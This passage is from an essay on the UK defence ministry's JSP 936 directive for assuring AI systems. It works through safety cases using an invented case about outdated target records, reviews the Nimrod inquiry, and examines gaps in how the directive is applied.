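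Who approves an individual project depends on its ethical risk rating. The organisation can approve minor and moderate risks. Major ones go to a defence-wide body, and severe or critical ones go to the second permanent secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers. The rating measures the risk that remains if every safeguard works as intended, so a dangerous system could be approved at a low level. For example, if a team assumes that officers will catch every outdated target, the remaining risk may look moderate, and nobody outside the organisation has to approve the project. Patriot's testers made a similar assumption about operators without checking it. A safer rule would let a safeguard lower the rating only after a trial had shown that it works.

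The directive also requires records and checks throughout a system's life:

| Stage | What the team must do |
|---|---|
| Start of the project | Assess the ethical risks, which determines who has to approve it |
| Requirements | Define the conditions in which the system will operate, and list the hazards that AI introduces |
| Data | Record where data came from, and keep separate sets for training, testing and independent verification |
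| Model | Supply the information that others need to use or adapt it with knowledge of the risks |
| Trials | Test across the intended conditions and at their limits, and show that the system behaves safely outside them |
| Use | Monitor both the system's performance and its surroundings |

The directive requires some information to accompany the model, but only recommends that this include known errors. This is a weakness, because the Patriot crews of 2003 needed that information most.

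Training is for both the operators of a system and the officers who decide when to use it. They should learn how the system behaves, what its limits are and how far to trust it in different conditions. The ministry considers it essential that they practise unusual cases, including ones where they must fall back on other ways of working.

If developers retrain a model, testers must check its old abilities as well as the new ones, because retraining can erase what it had learned. If engineers make a substantial change to the computers that run the model, somebody must show that the model still performs. For a new use, the ministry must re-examine who controls the system and who answers for it. If a system in operation behaves unacceptably, the unit must stop using it until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

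A minister confirmed in a written answer to Parliament that software from outside suppliers has to meet the same standard (Pollard, 2025, *Defence*). The directive warns that meeting it can be harder with AI than with traditional software, and that the ministry's teams may have to produce missing evidence themselves.

### The parts of a safety case

JSP 936 requires teams to include the particular risks of AI in the wider safety cases for their equipment, but it does not define a safety case. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, British regulations first required safety cases in 1984, for sites with major industrial hazards, and the nuclear, rail and aviation industries later adopted them. An organisation uses a safety case to show first itself, and then a regulator, that its activities are safe.

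A safety case starts with a claim specific enough to be proved wrong, such as "version 4 finds at least 90 per cent of trucks in daylight" rather than "the system is safe". The evidence is anything that bears on the claim, such as trial results, logs and inspections, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. For the truck detector, the argument would have to include reasons to believe that the test pictures resemble the images the drone will capture on patrol.

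Every argument also relies on assumptions, which are accepted without being shown to be true. A good safety case lists them, and it also lists the events that would make it unsafe to rely on the claim until someone has reviewed the evidence. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a proposal for the Pentagon, builds a similar method around explicit claims. It divides the work into preparing for assurance, establishing it and maintaining it for as long as the system is in use.

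Most claims of any importance are too broad for a single test, so a safety case breaks each one into smaller claims until someone can say what result would disprove each of them.

### An invented case about old target records

Suppose a developer claims that "the system alerts the user when a target record is out of date". The system, the people and the numbers here are invented, though the claim echoes the Minab strike, where it is still unclear what warning Maven's users saw. The claim depends on at least five smaller ones:

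| Smaller claim | Who answers for it | Test that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A record is out of date when no analyst has checked the site for 90 days | Commander | Compare 200 recently checked records with new satellite pictures. The claim fails if more than two sites have changed their use |
| The date in the record is the day an analyst last checked the site | *Nobody yet* | Correct the spelling in 50 old records in a copy of the database. The claim fails if any date changes |
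| The software flags every record with a date more than 90 days old | Developer | Enter records dated 89, 90 and 91 days ago. The claim fails at the first wrong or missing flag |
| The flag appears before the officer can approve the target | Integrator | Open 300 old records on the unit's own screens over a slow connection. The claim fails if an officer can approve one before seeing its flag |
| The officer notices the flag and knows what it means | Commander, through the unit's training | Plant 100 old records in an exercise. The claim fails if officers approve more than five of them |

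The developer might consider the job done when the software raises the flag, but the commander cares whether the officer noticed it. Writing out all five claims shows that the original sentence could mean either.

Small failures also add up. If each of the last four claims holds for 98 per cent of outdated records, and the failures are independent, officers will notice a flag on about 92 per cent of them (0.98⁴). About 15 of every 200 outdated records would go unnoticed, although each party could truthfully report a 98 per cent success rate. The trials might not reveal these failures either, because a claim that fails 2 per cent of the time has a 36 per cent chance of showing no failures in 50 trials.

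The claim with no owner began as an assumption in the developer's argument. Its engineers took the "last updated" field in the target database to be the date of the last check, but the office that runs the database changes that date after any edit. If a clerk corrects the spelling of a village, the record counts as new for another 90 days and the flag disappears, even if nobody has looked at the site for seven years.

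Neither office made a mistake in its own work. A model card like those in the American schemes could truthfully state that the software flags every record more than 90 days old, and its reader would not learn that the date refers to the last edit rather than the last check. But a safety case must name someone responsible for the assumption. The developer cannot vouch for somebody else's database, and the database office never promised that the date meant what the developer thought. A reviewer can see from the empty box, before anyone runs a test, that the claim depends on something nobody has agreed to keep true. The database office could then add a separate date for checks and take responsibility for it. Otherwise the developer would have to reduce the claim to "alerts the user when nobody has edited the record for 90 days", which is accurate but much less useful.

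This works only for assumptions that somebody thinks to write down. In 1991, Patriot's project office could have written down its assumption about how long units ran the system. If the units in the Gulf had been required to sign off on that assumption, Alpha Battery could hardly have done so.

The case should lapse when the developer releases a new version, the database office changes its date fields, or a unit without the training takes over. It should also lapse if officers start using the system for mobile missile launchers, whose positions can be out of date within an hour. The developer would probably not hear about the change of unit or the new use, so the commander has to be responsible for reporting them.

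### The Nimrod and the "tick-box" exercise

An RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe (Haddon-Cave, 2013, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*). BAE Systems, a British arms company, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009).

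Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, called this safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to passages quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*, but it missed the key dangers. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and the work became a "tick-box" exercise, according to quotations in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* adds that earlier incidents should have served as a warning.

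People who write a safety case believing that the system is safe will tend to look for evidence that agrees with them. The finished document can then do harm by reassuring people who might otherwise have inspected the system. According to Human Factors 101, the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft gave a false sense of security, and a proper assessment would have identified the risks from modifications such as the one for air-to-air refuelling.

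The main reply to this criticism is Haddon-Cave's own conclusion that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. He therefore blamed poor execution rather than the method. In a lecture to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) compared building a safety case to maintaining a motorcycle, a purely rational exercise that can be tedious or rewarding depending on one's attitude.

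However, a conscientious attitude is weak protection in a large organisation with a deadline, and the Nimrod's independent adviser did not prevent the failure. It would help more to write down in advance a test that could refute each claim, and to pay someone outside the project to run it. A sceptic can plant 100 old records in an exercise whether or not the people who wrote the safety case were conscientious.

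Reviewers may also disagree about what the results prove. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which reports on workshops with industry and other interested parties, found that auditors lack objective criteria for accepting a case and that guidelines differ on how to structure one. The thresholds in the invented table would reduce this disagreement, but someone still has to decide whether five missed records in 100 is tolerable.

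Where AI replaces a person or an older system, JSP 936 allows a team to argue that the AI is no riskier than what it replaces. This argument is reasonable if the team knows the old error rate. But if nobody counted how many outdated records the analysts missed, for example, the team could call the AI safe based only on an opinion about how it compares.

### Language models

The invented case concerned a simple rule about dates. If officers stop opening the records and ask a language model to summarise them, the case needs a sixth claim, that the summary never leaves out the flag. If testers asked 1,000 questions and found no omissions, they could claim a rate of fewer than about three in 1,000 summaries, by the same arithmetic applied earlier to Claude's refusals. That claim would cover only questions like the ones they asked, and an officer in a hurry may phrase the question differently.

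With conventional software, engineers could support the claim by pointing to the instructions that copy the flag. JSP 936 acknowledges that machine learning often breaks this link between a requirement and the program's details, and that this increases risk. The ministry accepts that nobody may be able to explain an individual decision, and relies on trials of overall performance instead. The argument for a language model is therefore weaker than for ordinary software, even when the trials go well.

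The integrator could avoid this problem by having ordinary software print the flag beside the summary, whatever the model wrote. No similar remedy exists for a claim that the summary itself is accurate. In the hardest cases, where too much uncertainty remains about the assurance itself, the directive says the ministry must not adopt the AI.

### Cases the public cannot read

A safety case for targeting software could help an enemy, as a public system card for Maven could, so the ministry has good reason to classify it. But the ministry's principle includes civilians' understanding, and if the safety case is classified, civilians will see neither its claims nor its tests. According to the ministry-backed *Supporting Resources*, Part 2 of JSP 936, which contains the toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is also unavailable to the public. An outsider can learn that a "major" risk needs approval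 at defence level, but not how a project is rated major.

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone* suggests a partial solution to the problem of trade secrecy that could also work for military secrecy. The supplier, manufacturer and operator would build one case out of modules, and a module's contents could stay hidden. For the target records, the ministry could publish the five claims, the office responsible for each and the conditions under which the case lapses, but withhold the test results. After an accident, legislators could at least ask whether the case had lapsed and who should have noticed. They would still need someone with a security clearance to check that the hidden contents supported the published claims.

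### The directive in use

The UK Ministry of Defence's own account of how the directive is working, *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), summarises statements from the senior officers of 17 organisations and describes the work as at a "formative stage". More than half of the organisations have introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. A shortage of qualified people was the biggest problem in all the statements, and organisations also reported a pressing need for more consistent contract terms. Some have appointed working-level officers who report AI incidents, much as Probasco and colleagues recommended for American units.

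These admissions are credible because they are unflattering to the ministry, but the report is no substitute for an audit. It doesn't give the number of systems assessed, tests failed or projects stopped. Its summary says that action will be taken on "the report's recommendations", but the published text doesn't list them. The report also says that the senior officers do not test or certify systems. In their annual statements they therefore vouch for an organisation's procedures, and a commander cannot infer from a statement that a particular detector works in fog.

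The ministry's ethics advisers were told that "Responsible AI is not free", according to UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024), which mentions training, skills and technical assurance among the things to budget for. In *AI Assurance in UK Defence*, Cockburn and Farrow (2026) examined the directive's requirements and found practical difficulties in applying them. techUK (2026) observed in May that governance was not evolving as fast as adoption. The Defence AI Centre has tried to close part of the gap with a handbook for practitioners, which the law firm Burges Salmon describes as an important indication of the evidence the ministry expects from suppliers.

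Contracts are a particular weakness. The directive requires teams to monitor performance "at an appropriate rate" and to keep assuring a model whenever somebody modifies it. But CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* finds that these duties have not yet become concrete contract terms. A supplier whose contract does not mention monitoring has little reason to pay for it, and the ministry might learn that its safety case has lapsed only after something goes wrong.

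The labelling rule shows how hard it is to judge compliance from outside. JSP 936 requires documents and images made with the help of AI to be clearly labelled, and the ministry labelled the directive's own foreword this way. The same rule would have helped the American officers who received the false report about the Chinese ship. In November, Thomas (2026) reported that a freedom of information request had found that the ministry does not centrally track AI use in policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify what AI generates. This does not prove a breach, because the directive requires labels rather than a central register and exempts low-risk office tools. But without a register, the ministry would struggle to show that staff are using the labels.

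Outside scrutiny has become less regular. The ministry's ethics panel met in December 2025 for the first time since February, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025). An AI Expert Advisory Group has since replaced it, according to *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* by Drone Wars, which campaigns against armed drones. Drone Wars takes this as a sign that the ministry now values expertise over ethics, though the new group could still discuss ethics.

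The same article reports that a new taskforce has £100 million to speed up AI adoption, along with "exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls". The UK Government's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* promises that the taskforce will bring "a fundamentally new approach" to fielding AI. It is unclear whether the exemptions extend to JSP 936. Even without an exemption, the directive lets teams depart from requirements they cannot meet, provided they assess and manage the added risk.

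That flexibility helps explain why Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, still call for mandatory testing and for openness about how the ministry uses AI, although JSP 936 uses "must" many times. They also describe an August agreement that gives Britain access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military systems on battlefield data. The directive requires the ministry to document where all such data came from, but for pictures that Ukrainian soldiers gathered under fire, it will have to rely on whatever records the soldiers had time to keep.
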